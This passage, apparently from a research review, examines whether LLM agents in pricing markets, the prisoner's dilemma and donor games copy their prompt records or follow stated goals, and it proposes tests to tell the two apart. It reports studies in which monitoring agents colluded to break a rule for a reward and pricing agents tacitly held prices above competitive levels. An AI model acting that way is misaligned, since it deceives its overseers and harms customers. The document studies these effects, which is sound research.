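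Agents can also extend the trend in a record. In the market where high forecasts raise the price, both models tended to forecast a further rise after a rise, as people did. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues describe a price bubble among GPT-3.5 agents that stopped growing when one agent lowered its forecast by 2.5, even though it still predicted a rise in its written reasoning. The researchers attribute the lower number to randomness in the model's output, so the agent's explanation did not show why the bubble ended.

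### Predicting the rival

In the prisoner's dilemma, the prompt usually states the payoffs, so the agent needs the record only to learn about the other player. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026), for example, gives a model the last ten rounds against an opponent with a fixed strategy, without naming the strategy or the game. The hypothesis is that the model works out what kind of opponent it faces from those rounds. Some prompts include this task explicitly, such as one in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) that contains both players' past actions and a request to predict the other player's strategy.

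A change in the opponent's strategy makes this harder, because the older part of the record is no longer a good guide. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025), models played against opponents that switched strategy partway through a game, and ten people played under the same conditions. According to the table of results, the best-performing model took an average of 3.7 rounds to recover after the switch, while people took 5.4.

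The rest of the paper is inconsistent about who adapted faster. The abstract describes the models as rivalling or surpassing people, but the introduction calls them slower and the list of contributions calls them worse. The discussion also reports that people cooperated more after the switch, but the table gives 62.3 per cent for people and 66.8 per cent for the model.

The payoffs in the table are also hard to reconcile with the reported cooperation rates. A player in this game gets at most 3 for cooperating and at most 5 for defecting. A player who cooperates in 66.8 per cent of rounds can therefore average no more than 0.668 × 3 + 0.332 × 5 = 3.66, but the model's reported average is 4.01. The two figures might cover different rounds, but the same problem appears in games where the opponent never switched. The model cooperated in 81.4 per cent of rounds in those games, which allows an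 average of at most 3.37, but its reported payoff is 4.25. With these contradictions and only ten human players, the experiment can't show whether models or people adapt faster.

### Copying a price

A direct test of copying would put the full record of another market into the prompt before the first period and compare the agent's prices with those of an agent that was not given the record. Published experiments of this kind in the pricing game are hard to find. Tran and Yu's experiment is similar, but its example is only a single line that contains a price.

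In one experiment, two very small models were given a line with the price 1.34 in their prompts before any further training. With this line, Qwen3-0.6B charged exactly 1.34 in 51 per cent of first periods, before it had seen any price from its rival, and its median price was 1.55. Without the line, it almost never charged 1.34, and its median price was 8.60, at which a firm sells practically nothing. Llama-3.2-1B charged exactly 1.34 in only 25 per cent of first periods, but the line lowered its median price from 7.98 to 1.32.

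Tran and Yu also tried a different number, 1.70, in the line they gave to a version of Qwen3-0.6B that they had trained by reinforcement learning. The model opened at 1.70 every time, and its median price was 1.69. The size of the number evidently mattered, so the line did more than make the model generally cautious.

An agent in its first period has seen no sales figures and no moves by its rival, so an opening price of exactly 1.34 can hardly come from learning demand or predicting the rival. But copying also earned these models far more than the prices they chose on their own, and an agent that knows nothing about the market might reasonably treat a price in its instructions as a hint. A test that separates imitation from instruction-following would need an example price that earns less than the agent's usual choice. These models also have about a billion parameters or fewer, and Llama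 copied less exactly, so the effect varies even at this size.

### How much of the record the agent sees

Giving agents a longer record of past play can reduce cooperation in repeated games. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave seven models records of between 0 and 80 past rounds in the prisoner's dilemma and three other games in which individual and joint interests conflict. Copies of the same model played each other. Each game had a 99 per cent chance of continuing after every round, up to a limit of 500, and the agents knew that another round was very likely.

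In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the record of earlier play grew longer. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1 per cent of rounds when its prompt included the last two rounds, but only 20.6 per cent when it included the last 80. In a game of trust, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation fell from 51.2 to 9.5 per cent over the same range, and its average reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19. In the other ten combinations, the agents cooperated at least 95 per cent of the time regardless of the record's length. Having no record usually reduced cooperation too. Each setting had only three runs, and results with long records varied widely between runs.

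Liu and colleagues suggest that a long record prolongs conflict by keeping old defections in the prompt. An agent that sees only the last two rounds soon stops seeing a defection, whereas one that sees 80 continues to see it and every act of retaliation that followed. To test whether the content or the length of the prompt reduced cooperation, they replaced the real record with an invented one of the same length in which the players cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially, so the agents could cooperate with a long prompt if it showed cooperative play.

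This shows that the content of a record can change play even when the payoffs and prompt length stay the same, but not how the agent uses the record. An agent that defects after reading a record full of defections may be copying them, or it may expect its rival to defect again. A test could separate these explanations by giving the agent a record in which it defected and its rival always cooperated. An agent that copies its own past would then defect, while one that reciprocates would cooperate.

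Some evidence suggests that the models were not simply copying the record. When Liu and colleagues had them answer without first writing out their reasoning, cooperation often fell less as the record grew. If the models had just been continuing a pattern in the text, reasoning should not have made the decline worse. Reasoning about a long list of past defections may instead have led them to play cautiously.

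In the pricing game, cooperation between firms means high prices, so customers would pay less if long records reduced cooperation there too. But Fish and colleagues' agents saw records of 100 periods and still kept prices high. Their agents may resemble the models that kept cooperating when given long records. The pricing game also lets a firm respond to a rival's price cut by lowering its own price only partway.

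The form of a record may matter as well as its length. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that some arrangements of pricing agents approach the monopoly price while others settle at the Nash price. In those that settle at the Nash price, agents get a summary of past prices and can see their rivals' prices. Huck and his co-authors also found that people competed more when they could see what each rival did, but the 2026 paper's competitive arrangements combine the summary with visible prices, so either could be the cause.

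Small changes in format alone can have large effects. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, described the same payoff-maximising player to GPT-5.2 in plain prose, in a list and in a table. The model played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma 30 times with each format, and its average cooperation differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. The same change shifted another model's average cooperation by only 1 point. If two records differ in both layout and content, it is therefore unsafe to credit the content for a difference in play, at least until someone has tried the other layout with the same model.

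### Persistence or inertia

A record can also keep a pattern of play going after the conditions that produced it have changed. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tested this with agents that checked each other's work. It found that when two agents had learned to break a rule together for a reward, their memory could keep them breaking it after the reward ended. Cahyono also tried to study persistence in the pricing game, but the attempt failed.

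The pilot used the model GPT-6-Luna with Fish and colleagues' profitability wording and their files for plans and insights. Five markets ran for 30 periods. Cahyono defined collusion as two periods in which both firms charged between about 1.70 (halfway from the Nash price to the monopoly price) and about 2.31 (20 per cent above the monopoly price). Three markets met this definition, and the other two stayed above the monopoly price. Each of these three markets then continued for ten more periods in three different ways.

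| Who continued | Periods with both prices in the range |
|---|---|
| Both original agents, with their records | 30 of 30 |
| One original agent and one with no memory | 9 of 30 |
| Two agents with no memory | 1 of 30 |

After the agents' records were wiped, the new agents left the range by charging too much, not by returning to competition. They opened near the price ceiling in their prompts, well above the monopoly price. The record seems to have lowered prices from a level that made little sense for the firm, rather than holding a cartel together. The line with 1.34 in Tran and Yu's experiment seems to have had much the same effect.

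Cahyono concluded that the pilot results could not be used to distinguish persistence from inertia, because the agents had no competitive price to fall back to. If new agents had charged about 1.47, continued high prices from agents with a record would have had to be explained by what they had learned about each other. Since new agents charged even more, the original pair might have been enforcing a high price, or each might merely have been repeating the last price in its record. A forced price cut in the saved markets could distinguish these two possibilities, because an agent that merely repeats its own last price would not respond.

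## Written strategies passed from one agent to the next

A firm can have a model turn a long record into a written strategy instead of pasting the whole record into an agent's prompt. Fish and colleagues changed prices by implanting a single sentence of advice from another run. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, passed the highest earners' strategies down through ten generations of agents. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, had a model write pricing advice from market records and revise it as new records came in.

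### The donor game

Vallinder and Hughes had 12 copies of the same model play a game of giving. Each agent starts with 10 units. In every round the agents form random pairs, and one agent in each pair decides how many of its units to give up. Its partner receives twice that number. Agents alternate between giving and receiving for 12 rounds, and no two agents meet more than once.

A donor loses units immediately, and the recipient never gets a chance to repay it. Giving can benefit the donor only if later donors treat generous agents better, which is called indirect reciprocity. To make this possible, the prompt shows the donor what share of its own units the recipient gave away in the previous round, what the recipient's partner in that round had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. The agents don't know how many rounds the game lasts, so they can't plan to stop giving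 at the end.

The gains from giving compound, as the table shows for groups in which every donor gives the same share.

| Share of units given in every round | Average units per agent after 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 20 per cent | 37 |
| 50 per cent | 394 |
| 100 per cent | 30,720 |

Vallinder and Hughes report the last figure, and the others follow from the same rules. Small differences in generosity therefore produce very large differences in final scores.

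### Ten generations of strategies

Before its first game, each agent describes its strategy in one sentence. Each generation plays the game twice, so that every agent gets one turn at the advantage of being a recipient in the final round. The six agents with the most units then survive, and six new ones replace the rest. The new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, but not the records of their games. Their prompt includes the instruction "Modify this advice to create your own strategy." Every agent starts again with 10 units, and the process continues for ten generations.

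Average final holdings rose over the generations for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, improved little for Gemini 1.5 Flash, and declined slightly in all five runs for GPT-4o. In each model's best run, the average share donated rose by 4.35 per cent per generation for Claude and 1.23 per cent for Gemini, and fell by 1.65 per cent for GPT-4o.

Two of Claude's five runs failed to produce cooperative communities, although Vallinder and Hughes describe it as doing so reliably. The first generation gave an average of 44 and 47 per cent in the failed runs, and 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the successful ones. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group that starts below some threshold will inevitably stop giving. Five runs are too few to establish a threshold, but they show that the same model and instructions can lead to very different outcomes.

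In another version of the game, a donor could instead punish the recipient by spending some of its own units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude's average holdings rose, Gemini's fell sharply and GPT-4o's hardly changed. Gemini agents punished in 14.29 per cent of encounters, GPT-4o agents in 1.65 per cent and Claude agents in 0.06 per cent, or about four of Claude's 7,200 encounters, counting both games in each generation. So few punishments can hardly have raised Claude's holdings directly. Agents also read in the prompt that others might punish them, which may have made them more generous. Claude's gain could also be due to chance, because there were only five runs and they varied widely.

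### Selection and rewriting

Strategies can change between generations because some agents drop out, or because new agents alter what they read. Let g be the average share given by one generation, s the average among its survivors, and n the average among the new agents. If the survivors go on giving as before, the average changes by

(s + n)/2 − g = (s − g) + (n − s)/2

The first term on the right is the effect of selection and the second is the effect of rewriting. For example, if a generation gives 50 per cent on average, its survivors give 52 and the new agents give 56, the average rises by 4 points, 2 from selection and 2 from rewriting.

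Among agents that others treat equally well, the one that gives least keeps most. Similarly, in the theory of copying the best earner, the firm that expands output earns more than its rivals. A generous agent can therefore outlast a mean one only if donors withhold units from the mean one. In six generations of Claude's best run, the survivors had given more than the agents that dropped out, compared with two generations of GPT-4o's best run. Vallinder and Hughes take this as a sign that Claude's strategies punished free riders, though they call the effect quite weak.

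New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Part of each trend may therefore come from how the model tends to rewrite text, regardless of which strategies earned the most. The experiment can't separate this effect from selection for high earnings, because it has no condition in which survival is random.

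Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, included a condition with random selection in an experiment on arithmetic. Twenty agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, differing only in their opening instructions, answered multiplication problems for 25 rounds. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a rewritten copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable agents. The agents never learned how the market paid them or whether their answers were right. In the random condition, two agents chosen by chance dropped out each round instead, and the experimenters chose at random whose instructions to copy.

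| What the market rewarded | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37 per cent | 94 per cent |
| Short replies | 37 per cent | 10 per cent |
| Nothing (random survival) | 38 per cent | 67 per cent |

In the random condition, which had no selection, accuracy rose by 29 points, about half the rise in the market that rewarded accuracy. The 29-point rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, so rewriting alone may not have caused it. But without this condition for comparison, a reader would have credited the whole rise in the other market to selection. Selection did have an effect, since final accuracy was significantly higher in the market that rewarded accuracy (94 per cent) than in the random condition (67 per cent).

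The market for short replies shows that selection can also change traits nobody meant to change. It charged agents for the length of their replies and paid the same for right and wrong answers. Instructions such as "You are a silent calculator" spread because they saved money, and accuracy collapsed because the model needed to write out its working. Similarly, a firm that keeps its most profitable pricing strategies may unintentionally favor strategies that avoid undercutting rivals.

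Selection also reduces variety. In eight of the ten runs of that market, all the final instructions descended from those of a single first-generation agent. When successful agents have similar strategies, those strategies may therefore be copies of one rather than independent discoveries.

### Selection with newer models

The models in the donor game date from 2024, and the closest later studies changed the game as well as the models. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), for instance, studies a donation game in which agents can gossip, one of the extensions Vallinder and Hughes proposed. Two other studies test how selection acts on strategies that newer models wrote for different games.

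Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, asked four models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the prisoner's dilemma and turn them into code. He then simulated populations of 12 players, in which attitudes that earned more tended to replace the others until only one was left. The code didn't change as it spread, so the results reflect selection among the original strategies.

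When the three attitudes started in equal numbers and players made no mistakes, cooperative players took over most often for 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. Aggressive players never won more than 27 per cent of simulations for any combination, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models, whereas GPT-4o had come last in the donor game. However, when aggressive players started with 8 of the 12 places and 10 per cent of moves were reversed at random, they won between 52 and 77 per cent of simulations, compared with the 67 per cent expected by chance.

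Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, found much less cooperation in larger groups. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies with either a selfish or a collective aim. In their simulation, 512 users tended to copy the model and aim of users who earned more. In a game where contributions are doubled and shared equally, players who met in groups of four ended 65 per cent of the way from the lowest possible total payoff to the highest, compared with only 4 per cent in groups of 64. Large groups also did worse in two other games.

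A contributor gets back half of each unit contributed in a group of four, but only a thirty-second in a group of 64. Small groups also differ more from each other. Some contain only cooperative players, who may earn more than the selfish players in other groups, so users copy them. In a large mixed group, the selfish players almost always earn more than the cooperative ones.

Players in this experiment also saw only how many others had cooperated, not who, so a strategy could punish defectors only by punishing everybody. The two-firm pricing game is more like the prisoner's dilemma, where a strategy can punish the one opponent it faces. This makes it easier for selection to preserve strategies that keep prices high, which benefit the firms at their customers' expense.

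### Turning market records into advice

Tian's agents, which ran on GPT-5.2, played a two-firm pricing game like the one Fish and colleagues used, but with price sensitivity that drifted over time. Each market lasted 30 periods. The agents' basic instructions were to maximise the user's profit and explore a wide range of prices. In the baseline, they received no further advice.

After both firms had played in four different markets, a language model, called separately, revised the advice eight times in a row, once for each firm's record and notes from each market. The model had to aim for high total profit and give only general advice, with no specific prices or profits. Both firms then received the same revised advice and played again. This cycle ran three times.

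| Round | Main additions to the advice |
|---|---|
| 1 | Judge a price by its distance from the rival's; confirm a good price before settling on it; reverse a change that makes sales drop sharply |
| 2 | Follow rivals' prices upwards and keep a steady gap; don't change course after a single bad period |
| 3 | Usually charge somewhat less than the leading firm; avoid equal prices and the highest price; stop experimenting sooner |

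Unlike Vallinder and Hughes, Tian did not select strategies by their results, and the procedure does not discard a revision if profits fall. But the rewriter's aim pushes the advice in a similar direction to selecting the market with the highest combined profit, because both firms use the same advice, and a rule that helps one firm only by taking profit from the other does not raise the total.

Agents without advice already charged supracompetitive prices, and total profit didn't change significantly in any round. After the third round, however, the firms' individual profits were significantly closer to what they would earn at the monopoly prices than in the baseline (p = 0.0303). With three rounds and two measures to compare, one result at that level is fairly weak evidence.

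The average distance from monopoly profit can shrink without any rise in total profit. In the usual two-firm game, a firm charging 1.66 earns 0.412 while its rival, charging 1.925, earns 0.201. Their profits are on average 0.105 away from the monopoly level of 0.337. If they split the same total equally, each would earn 0.306 and the average distance would fall to 0.031. Tian reports that the agents with advice divided profits more evenly and kept steadier prices.

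Tian concludes that the advice made tacit collusion more stable. Prices could also have been steadier simply because agents experimented less, since the basic instructions were to explore widely and the third version of the advice included an instruction to stop experimenting sooner. The advice Tian prints contains no threat to punish a rival that undercuts, and Tian did not test how one firm would respond if the other were forced to cut its price.

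Tian also tried the advice in four markets that had different demand and that the rewriter had not seen. Prices there were again steady and above the competitive level. The advice contained no prices, so the agents can't have copied one from it. But agents without any advice also keep prices high, so high prices in the new markets are not by themselves evidence that the advice taught agents to collude.

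### What a summary keeps and loses

Summarising a record can help an agent use it. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025), agents repeatedly chose routes through a network that slowed as more of them used it. Agents that read a summary of past rounds, usually in a table, played closer to equilibrium and changed routes less than those that read the full conversation. A program compiled these summaries and kept the same items from every round.

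A model that writes its own summary may leave out what matters and then do worse than it would with no summary. In *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a model repeatedly rewrote its notes on tasks involving apps such as email. At one step, the notes shrank from 18,282 tokens (short pieces of text) to 122, and accuracy fell from 66.7 to 57.1 per cent, below the 63.7 per cent the model scored without notes. This is one case, and the tasks were not economic games.

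The strategies passed on in the donor game include a rule and its score, but not the conditions that produced the score. A generous agent may have done well because its neighbours happened to be generous. The new agents also can't see the strategies that failed, so they can't check whether those followed the same rule. In a pricing market, the rule "hold the high price" could come from a record in which rivals punished every price cut or from one in which nobody tried a cut. An agent that reads only the rule can't tell which.

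### Copied strategies or a better understanding of the game

The donor game can't cleanly separate copying from instruction-following, because the prompt tells new agents to modify the strategies they read. Still, some of their text suggests that strategies grew longer without showing a better understanding of the rules. One tenth-generation Claude strategy increased donations in the final 14 per cent of rounds, although agents never knew how many rounds there were. Another raised its percentages every three rounds until round 15 and then lowered them, in a game of 12 rounds. The final-round increase and the decrease after round 15 never take effect, so selection can't remove them because they don't change an agent's score.

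Other parts of the strategies probably affected play. When Vallinder and Hughes showed donors only the recipient's last donation, and not the earlier ones in the chain, cooperation among Claude agents increased less. This is consistent with the agents' strategies taking earlier donations into account. But an agent can apply an inherited rule correctly without knowing why it works, and Pilgrim and colleagues' agents became more accurate without knowing that accuracy was rewarded.

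Tian's advice mixes correct and mistaken ideas about the market. By the second round it contained the right formula for profit. But it also included warnings about sudden drops in demand, or "cliffs", and about special effects when prices are equal. The demand formula is smooth and has neither, although sales can fall steeply enough for "cliff" to be a useful approximation if the products are close substitutes. The advice also included tracking competitors' lowest, middle and highest prices, which are all the same when there is only one competitor.

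Changing the rules would better test whether agents understand the strategies they read or only copy them. New agents could read the strategies of Claude's tenth generation, then play a game in which recipients get only half of what donors give up, so universal giving makes the group poorer. An agent that copied the strategies would still open by donating around 60 per cent of its units, while one that understood why giving had worked would keep them. Vallinder and Hughes tried multipliers of 1.5 and 3, but they evolved new strategies for each, and giving increased the group's total in both.

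## When examples and instructions disagree

When the examples in the pricing game show good play, copying them and following the goal lead to the same choice. Suppose a firm tells its agent to maximise the two firms' joint profit and shows it records in which both firms charge 1.925. An agent that copies the records will charge 1.925, and so will one that works out the best price for that goal. The firm can't tell which kind of agent it has by showing it more records of the same kind.

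Records in which every price is 1.925 fit both "charge 1.925" and "charge whatever earns the most", so the agent can't tell from the records alone which rule to follow. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) tested a similar ambiguity by having a language model infer a rule from two, four or eight examples and apply it to a new case. The model was less accurate when the examples fitted several rules than when they fitted only one, and the gap generally widened with more examples.

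### Three tests

Researchers can separate imitation from instruction-following by changing the examples, the profits listed in them, or the goal. The table shows what each change should do if the rival always charges 1.925 and the agent knows this.

| Test | What the agent reads | Agent that copies | Agent that follows the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory examples | Every example shows 1.925, but the goal is this period's profit | 1.925 | 1.66 |
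| Shuffled payoffs | Most examples show 1.925, and the profits listed for 1.925 and 1.66 trade places | 1.925 before and after | The price with the higher listed profit |
| Changed goal | The examples stay the same, but the goal changes from joint profit to the agent's own profit this period | 1.925 both times | 1.925, then 1.66 |

The prompt has to state what the rival will charge and that only the current period counts. Otherwise, the agent might keep to 1.925 to avoid punishment in later periods. With shuffled payoffs, the prompt has to leave out the demand formula, because the agent could use it to work out that the listed profits are false.

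An agent that doesn't respond to shuffled payoffs may also be ignoring the examples. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, describe earlier work by Min and colleagues, who randomised the answers in examples and found that this often had little effect. The models in that earlier work seemed to use the examples to recognise the type of task and then relied on what they had learned in training. Researchers therefore also need to test the agent without examples. If it still charges 1.925, it may not have copied that price from the examples.

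### A simple model of the choice

Most agents probably fall somewhere between pure copying and pure instruction-following. A simple formula can represent the mixture. It is a teaching device, not an established account of how language models choose. For two actions A and B, it sets the log-odds of A (the natural logarithm of the probability of A divided by the probability of B) to

log(P(A) / P(B)) = b × (profit from A − profit from B) + c × log(examples of A / examples of B)

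Profit here means profit as the stated goal defines it. b measures how strongly the agent responds to the goal, and c measures how strongly it responds to how often each action appears in the examples. An agent with b = 0 and c = 1 chooses each action with the same frequency as in the examples. An agent with c = 0 ignores the examples.

Suppose the goal is this period's profit and the agent expects its rival to stay at 1.925. Of 20 examples, 18 show 1.925 and 2 show 1.66. Charging 1.925 earns 0.3375 and charging 1.66 earns 0.4117. With b = 20 and c = 1, the log-odds of 1.925 are

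20 × (0.3375 − 0.4117) + log(18/2) = −1.48 + 2.20 = 0.71

The agent copies the common price with a probability of 0.67, even though doing so gives up 18 per cent of the profit it could have earned.

The next table shows the percentage of choices in which this agent, a pure copier and a pure instruction-follower would each charge 1.925.

| Examples of 1.925 and 1.66 | Goal | Copier (b = 0, c = 1) | Instruction-follower (b = 35, c = 0) | Mixed (b = 20, c = 1) |
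|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 and 2 | Joint profit | 90 | 90 | 97 |
| 18 and 2 | Own profit this period | 90 | 7 | 67 |
| 10 and 10 | Own profit this period | 50 | 7 | 18 |
| 2 and 18 | Own profit this period | 10 | 7 | 2 |

In the top row, the examples show good play for the stated goal, and the copier and the instruction-follower behave identically. When only the goal changes, their behavior differs by 83 percentage points.

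### Data that would identify b and c

One condition isn't enough to estimate both b and c. If an agent charges 1.925 in 67 per cent of its choices after seeing 18 examples of that price, b could be 20 and c could be 1. But b could also be 0 and c about 0.32, which would mean the agent copies weakly and ignores profit.

Showing ten examples of each price solves this problem. The frequency term becomes log(10/10) = 0, so the log-odds depend only on b. If the agent charges 1.925 in 18.5 per cent of its choices, the log-odds are −1.48, and dividing by the profit difference of −0.074 gives b = 20. The change in log-odds between this condition and the one with 18 and 2 examples gives c. With 100 independent answers in each condition, the standard errors would be about 3.5 for b and 0.15 for c.

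Researchers could also estimate b by changing the goal but not the examples. Choosing 1.925 instead of 1.66 lowers the agent's own profit by 0.074 but raises joint profit by 0.062. Changing the goal from own profit to joint profit should therefore raise the log-odds of choosing 1.925 over 1.66 by 0.137 × b.

The formula leaves out a good deal. It treats 9 examples against 1 the same as 90 against 10, and it implies that an agent with a positive c would never choose an action missing from the examples. Adding one to each count avoids the second problem. The formula also assumes that the effects of the goal and the examples add up, and that the order of the goal and the examples in the prompt doesn't matter.

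### Repeating frequent actions

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) ran a test in which an action's frequency was unrelated to its reward. Google's Gemma2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters chose among ten buttons, each with its own average reward, and the prompt told them to maximise their total reward. The researchers filled each model's record with random choices and then repeated the last one up to 100 times. The repeated button had only a 10 per cent chance of being the best.

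The 2-billion-parameter model chose the most frequent button 96 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the 27-billion-parameter model. In the formula, c was large for the small model and close to zero for the large one. But the record contained choices attributed to the agent itself, so the result may not apply to examples from other players.

The large model had a different weakness. It usually chose the best button it had already tried and neglected the rest. In 50 rounds played from the start, the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried an average of 6.5 of the ten buttons.

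An agent like this could pass the test with shuffled payoffs and still be unable to go beyond its examples. Suppose a record shows a firm earning 0.337 at a price of 1.925 and 0.368 at 1.473, while its rival stays at 1.925. The agent would charge 1.473 because it earned more, but it would never discover that 1.66 earns 0.412. A good test should therefore leave the best price out of the examples.

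Correct reasoning didn't always lead to the right action either. Schmied and colleagues asked the 27-billion-parameter model to use a standard formula that gives a bonus to buttons with few tries. It identified the right button in 87 per cent of cases. Even when its calculations were correct, it chose the best button it had already tried 58 per cent of the time and the one the formula favoured only 21 per cent. (The paper's introduction gives 64 per cent instead of 58.) An agent's written reasoning is therefore weak evidence that it followed the goal, and researchers have to look at its actions.

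Having the agent try every button once at the start helped more than any other change. With this rule, the largest model did almost as well as the formula, so missing information had caused much of its trouble. Reinforcement learning on the rewards also reduced copying in the smallest model. When the record contained no more than ten repetitions, the rate at which this model chose the most frequent button in the record fell from 70 to 35 per cent, but the rate remained high after many repetitions.

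Copying can be useful when the examples are good. The same researchers trained the smallest model on 32,000 games played using the formula, and it performed about as well as the formula.

### Instructions against demonstrations

An instruction can change play almost completely when no examples oppose it. In *M-CARE* (2026), two copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in about 95 per cent of cases in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but mostly defected when their prompts told them to be competitive. The effect of such instructions varied by game and was much smaller in chess.

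In *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, Camassa and Shiller (2026) tested whether models follow an instruction when examples contradict it. A user told the model to behave in a certain way, such as answering in a particular language. The conversation then contained up to 50 replies that followed a different pattern, written by the researchers but presented as the model's own. Across 16 instructions, the 13 models' average rates of following the instruction ranged from 1 to 99 per cent. These rates were largely unrelated to the models' general capability.

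A firm therefore can't assume that a more capable model will prioritize its goal over its examples. The larger Gemma2 model copied less than the smaller one, but that comparison covers only one family of models. The replies in Camassa and Shiller's test also looked like the model's own past behaviour, so a record of another firm's prices might have less influence.

Even one example can reverse an instruction. Goworek and Dubossarsky told the model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to treat one word as another, for instance "letter" as "mouse". They then had it complete a sentence about a cat chasing something small and grey. Averaged over 870 word pairs, the instruction raised the substitute word's probability from 0 to 59 per cent and lowered the ordinary word's probability from 18 to 2 per cent.

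The researchers then inserted one sentence between the instruction and the question. When the sentence used "mouse" in the normal way, the model went back to preferring "mouse". When it used "letter" in place of "mouse", as the instruction said, the model's preference barely changed. Without the instruction, the inserted sentences had little effect. The teaching formula can't produce this pattern, because it gives an example the same effect on the log-odds whatever the instruction says. A pricing experiment should therefore test the goal alone, the examples alone and both together.

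The inserted sentence always came after the instruction, which may have increased its influence. *Position, Role or Label?* (2026) tested pairs of conflicting instructions inside realistic documents. Models followed the later instruction more than half the time in 25 of 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting. If a pricing prompt always puts the goal first and the examples last, its results may reflect the order. Reversing the order in half the runs would show how much it matters.

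A prompt can also tell a model how much weight to give the examples. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin and Andriianov (2026) found that examples from one narrow area could make models behave badly well beyond that area. Telling the models to put safety first reduced this effect, while telling them to put the context first increased it.

### Changing the goal in a pricing market

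In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues changed the agents' goal and kept the rest of the prompt the same. Patient agents had a discount factor of 0.95, while one-period agents had a factor of 0, so only current profit counted for them. The researchers also tried pairs of patient agents in which one couldn't see its rival's past prices. The agents had no outside examples, only the record of their own market.

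Each condition had ten runs with a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model and five with GPT-5-mini. A run ended once the two prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. The table gives average prices. The last column comes from a separate set of GPT-5-mini runs in which the prompt also included an instruction to avoid collusion.

| Pair of agents | DeepSeek | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini, told to avoid collusion |
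|---|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 1.80 | 2.31 | 1.04 |
| One patient, one one-period | 1.62 | 2.00 | 1.05 |
| Both one-period | 1.47 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| Both patient, unequal data | 1.58 | 2.09 | 1.44 |

The DeepSeek agents responded to the goal much as theory predicts. Two one-period agents charged the Nash price, and two patient agents reached a price index of 0.73. With one impatient agent, the index fell to 0.32. By contrast, Fish and colleagues' instruction to prefer earlier profits had hardly changed GPT-4's prices.

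GPT-5-mini's prices moved in the same direction but went too far. If both firms charge 2.31, each earns 0.239, only slightly more than the 0.223 at the Nash price. If both charge 1.05, each earns about 0.02. A one-period agent facing a rival at 1.05 could more than triple its profit by charging 1.33. These agents reacted to the change in their goal but did not choose the price that best served it. A researcher who checked only whether prices fell would wrongly count this as good instruction-following.

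### Unequal access to prices

A patient firm has less reason to hold a high price if its rival may not notice a cut. Let D be the profit from undercutting for one period, C the profit from keeping the high price, N the profit at the Nash price, and r the chance that the rival notices a cut. If the rival punishes every cut it notices by charging the Nash price forever, Keppo and colleagues' model says that keeping the high price pays when

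d ≥ (D − C) / ((D − C) + r × (C − N))

where d is the firm's discount factor. With the profits from the two-firm game, the threshold is 0.39 if the rival notices every cut, 0.56 if it notices half, and 0.87 if it notices one in ten. A firm with a discount factor of 0.95 would be deterred even if its rival noticed only 4 per cent of cuts.

The DeepSeek agents were therefore more sensitive to missing data than the formula suggests they needed to be. Hiding the rival's prices from one firm lowered the price index from 0.73 to 0.23. That firm's agent could still have detected a large price cut by the rival from its own sales. If the rival cut its price from 1.925 to 1.66, for example, the firm's share of customers would fall from 36 to 22 per cent.

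In one run that Keppo and colleagues describe, the agent that couldn't see its rival's prices kept its own price at 1.60. The other agent first tried a higher price, learned from the record that its rival didn't respond, and eventually settled at 1.55. This is close to 1.53, the most profitable price against a rival that always charges 1.60. Although the agent was patient, it had no reason to keep its price up once its choices no longer affected its rival's.

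### Different rivals and more sellers

Keppo and colleagues also paired a patient DeepSeek agent with a Q-learning program trained beforehand. Prices never settled within 1,000 periods. The lower of the two prices ended at 1.51 on average when the program had stopped learning and 1.58 when it continued. Using a smaller DeepSeek model as the rival made little difference to prices, which averaged 1.78, but the agents took more than twice as long to settle.

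They also added more patient DeepSeek agents, but compared all the results with the two-firm Nash price of 1.47, which is too high for larger markets. The next table uses the correct benchmark for each number of sellers.

| Sellers | Nash price | Monopoly price | Price charged | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.47 | 1.93 | 1.80 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 1.63 | 0.42 |
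| 5 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 1.51 | 0.26 |

The five-seller price is below 1.47 but still 15 per cent above the Nash price for five sellers. Because these markets never settled, it is an average of the lowest price in each market's final period, so the average over all sellers was at least as high.

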